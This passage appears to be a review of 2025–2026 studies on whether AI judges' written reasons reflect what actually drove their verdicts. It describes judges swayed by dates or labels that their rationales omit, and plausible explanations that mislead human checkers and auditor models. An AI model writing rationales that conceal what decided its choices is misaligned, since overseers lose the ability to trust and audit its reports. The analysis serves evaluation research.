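Two judges' reasons mentioned the cues much more often on ELI5. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen 3 235B's, but it still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. The author's ethnicity appeared in 25% and 46% of their reasons but produced net shifts of only 0 and 3 points. Someone searching the reasons for signs of bias would miss the effect of dates on Claude 3 Haiku's choices and find ethnicity in Gemma's reasons, even though it caused no net shift in Gemma's choices.

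Some of these cues could be useful evidence, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. A judge could reasonably consider them, but its written reason should then mention them. A newer date is less clearly a reason to rate a story higher.

All six judges are now old, and the prompt asked for a short reason without a rubric. Requiring a reason under each criterion gives a judge less freedom, which might make its reasons closer to how it actually decided. But it could also give the judge more places to justify a preference it already has.

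### Does judging by criterion help?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of judging pairs of summaries. In the first, free judging, the model gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, it wrote notes on those four criteria, with supporting quotations, and then scored the summaries from these notes, which it could no longer change.

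The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr families. In most experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 ties and the other 92.

Each judge saw the pairs without labels and then with different labels. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older kind of summarising program, and the "swapped" labels reversed this. A third set contained credible-looking badges that carried no information. The table shows how often the judges preferred summary 1, averaged over the five models.

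| Way of judging | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| By criterion | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Locked notes | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts in the first two rows, but it is unclear how. Swapping them should have moved the judges to summary 2 if they favoured summaries attributed to a language model, but most still preferred summary 1. Another table in the paper shows the opposite result for free judging, where swapping the labels shifted verdicts 21 to 25 points towards summary 2. Tapwal and colleagues don't reconcile the two results.

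Their main measure of how far verdicts follow a label also hides some of the change:

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

L is the increase in verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. Any decrease counts as zero. When Gemma judged freely, true labels raised its preference for summary 1 from 54% to 100%. All of the change was in the label's direction, so the score is 1. Swapped labels, which favoured summary 2, also raised the preference for summary 1, to 80%, so the score is 0. Tapwal and colleagues describe scores like this 0 as negligible anchoring, although the swapped labels moved Gemma's verdicts by 26 points.

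To study the rationales, they took cases where the verdict stayed the same and measured how much the wording changed. A program converts each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 for identical rationales and 1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. The reported distances after adding labels, 0.75 to 0.81, are hard to believe because a distance of 0.78 means a cosine similarity of −0.56. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be close to opposites. These figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, which the researchers also calculated.

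A second experiment gave more plausible distances. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and measured how the verdicts and rationales changed. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Effect of padding | Free | By criterion | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Distance between rationales | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
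| Rationales that matched the cue, such as by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Judging by criterion therefore increased rationalisation on these measures, even though conciseness was one of the four criteria. The results were almost the same when the researchers gave one summary a more confident tone. They nevertheless conclude that judging by criterion and locked notes both reduce rationalisation.

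The effect on verdicts may be smaller than it looks. Free judges never called a tie, so they already preferred summary 1 about half the time, and that share could rise by at most 49 points. Criterion-based judges called a tie in 76% of unlabelled pairs, so their share could rise by about 86 points. True labels produced 84% of the largest possible rise in free judging and 75% in criterion-based judging. A similar adjustment could remove most of the difference under padding, but it would not explain why the rationales changed more.

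The criterion-based prompt is also a weak test of a filled-in rubric. The printed version lists the four criteria but requires only a verdict and an explanation of two to four sentences, so a judge could follow it without writing anything about conciseness. A better test would require a separate reason under each criterion.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

With locked notes, the judges' verdicts hardly changed under any of the labels. In one test, Tapwal and colleagues replaced swapped labels with the true ones and let the judges revise their verdicts. Free judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, criterion-based judges 76% to 82%, and judges with locked notes only 5% to 22%. The study did not test how often judges revise when asked again without new labels, so being asked again may explain some of these changes.

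The judges with locked notes called a tie in about 89% of pairs, with or without labels, and the two people who checked the sample usually agreed. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it could never identify the better summary. Researchers could test whether the judges call ties regardless of quality by repeating the comparison on pairs where people agree that one summary is better.

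The labels were also in the prompt when the judge wrote the notes, so it could have looked for strengths in one summary and faults in the other. Locking the notes wouldn't undo that. The judge was told to score only from the notes, but it may not have done so. Nobody edited the notes to see whether the scores changed, as Somov and colleagues did with checklists.

A stricter procedure would hide the labels from the judge while it writes its notes, then give only the notes to a second model for scoring. The summaries could then affect the scores only through the notes. Someone would still have to check that the notes were accurate and included the important evidence.

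### When the reason comes after the verdict

A reason should at least support the verdict next to it. In September 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on individual rubric criteria in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B judged medical and scientific answers written by two small models, giving a yes or no and an explanation for each criterion.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then audited the explanations. An explanation for a yes had to cover every part of the criterion, and an explanation for a no had to identify at least one part that the answer missed or contradicted. Explanations that were too vague to justify the verdict failed the audit.

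The test covered eight combinations of judge, answering model and subject. In seven of them, explanations supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict first. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it.

Writing the explanation first can make the verdict better or worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate explanation may mislead a weak judge. They compared judges that gave the verdict first, gave the explanation first, or gave no explanation. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate in five of the eight combinations, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. It also made the judges more lenient than giving the explanation first, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed.

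These results give developers a reason to ask for the verdict first. Small models trained with a judge that gives its verdict first had or tied for the best score in 12 of 16 comparisons. But the explanations in the training records would then be commentary on rewards the judge had already decided.

In seven of the eight combinations, explanations supported the model's answer more often when it was a yes or no than when it was a rating from 0 to 10. This may be because one missing requirement is enough to justify a no, while the difference between a 6 and a 7 is much harder to explain. Checking all the criteria in one call made Qwen2.5 3B's explanations much less consistent with its verdicts, but had mixed effects on the consistency of GPT-OSS-20B's.

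The auditor is also a language model and may miss contradictions. Even a perfect auditor could show only that the reason and the verdict are consistent. Claude 3 Haiku could pass the same audit by writing that the story it chose has a good plot, without mentioning the date that changed its choice.

### When a judge and a doctor agree

A judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini judge whether medical answers left out information that patients need. The models judged 540 answers from MedExpert, where clinicians had listed omissions and their severity, and 1,281 from HealthBench.

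A clinician and a model judge both rated one answer, about lifting weights during pregnancy, as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's written reason was that the answer should explain when to stop exercising and which conditions, such as preeclampsia, make weightlifting unsafe. A comparison of only their verdicts would count this as a success for the judge.

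DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the reasons in all such cases:

| Shared verdict | Number of cases | Same main reason | Partly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | about 1% | 49.3% |

The scoring in the first row is lenient, because extra complaints didn't count against the judges. If a judge listed ten omissions and one matched the clinician's, the two sets of reasons counted as the same.

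Some of the agreement on verdicts must be luck. About 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, so a judge that called answers incomplete at random would usually be right. The judges were poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, where guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding a checklist test in which the judges used the same criteria as the reference labels.

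Having the model write its own checklist for each question did not solve the problem on MedExpert. When the model called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not, 81% of the errors came from gaps the clinician considered non-essential, the highest share for any type of rubric. When model judges failed to flag an incomplete answer, their written reasons usually did not mention the omission the clinician had identified.

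The exact percentages depend on GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges. The HealthBench "clinician" verdicts depend partly on a model too, because GPT-4.1 decided which of the doctors' criteria each answer met.

A judge's reason can accurately explain its verdict even when it differs from a doctor's. The judge may well have marked the weightlifting answer down because it didn't mention preeclampsia. But a system that used this reason to rewrite the answer would add a section on preeclampsia and still omit the warning about falling weights.

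### Do the reasons help readers catch mistakes?

None of the reader experiments here gave people a rubric that a model judge had filled in with a reason under each criterion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an assistant for people who check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are accurate. It splits each sentence into separate claims, quotes evidence from the web, explains and rates each claim, and then rates the whole sentence.

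Jain and colleagues tested ten versions that showed people different parts of this output. They focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. Its ratings were right for 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people working without help. When people saw its explanations, ratings and confidence, they relied on it too much. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the assistant was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong.

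The researchers then used the assistant's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere. Over all 1,918 sentences, the combined ratings were 91.3% accurate when people saw the evidence and 89.3% accurate when they worked without help. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the versions that pushed people towards a rating began to make them less accurate.

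The quotations in a filled-in rubric may be more useful to a reviewer than the ticks and explanations. This may apply mainly to doubtful cases, because a different version of the assistant worked best on the full set of sentences.

Other studies tested explanations of a single answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult maths and science problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The participants had studied these subjects at school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

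| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People accepted many more right answers, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by four points with a one-sided argument and didn't rise with the full reasoning. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but the seven-point difference could easily be chance, because each group had 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers.

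Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and R1's own reasoning 56.5% of the time. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so the argument played no part in producing the answer. A clear reason under a rubric criterion could mislead a teacher in the same way.

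Explanations can still help people judge better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Their accuracy was 72.5% when they saw the AI's prediction with a language model's explanation and 48.5% when they saw only the prediction. With explanations, they also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong. LSAT questions contain the information needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the text. A teacher with the essay at hand can likewise check a reason that refers to a particular passage, but not a general complaint about a lack of depth.

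Specific reasons also helped in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with an AI. Explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

Greater trust may make people less likely to check that evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only a source document with people who also had a language model's explanation. The second group trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, although they didn't trust the explanation more than the document. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

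Having a second model review the reasons creates a similar risk. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges on answers with and without explanations. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached, and deliberately persuasive explanations had no greater effect. Of the answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the added explanation gave the answer no support. It may therefore be safer for the second model to reach its own verdict before it sees the first judge's reasons.
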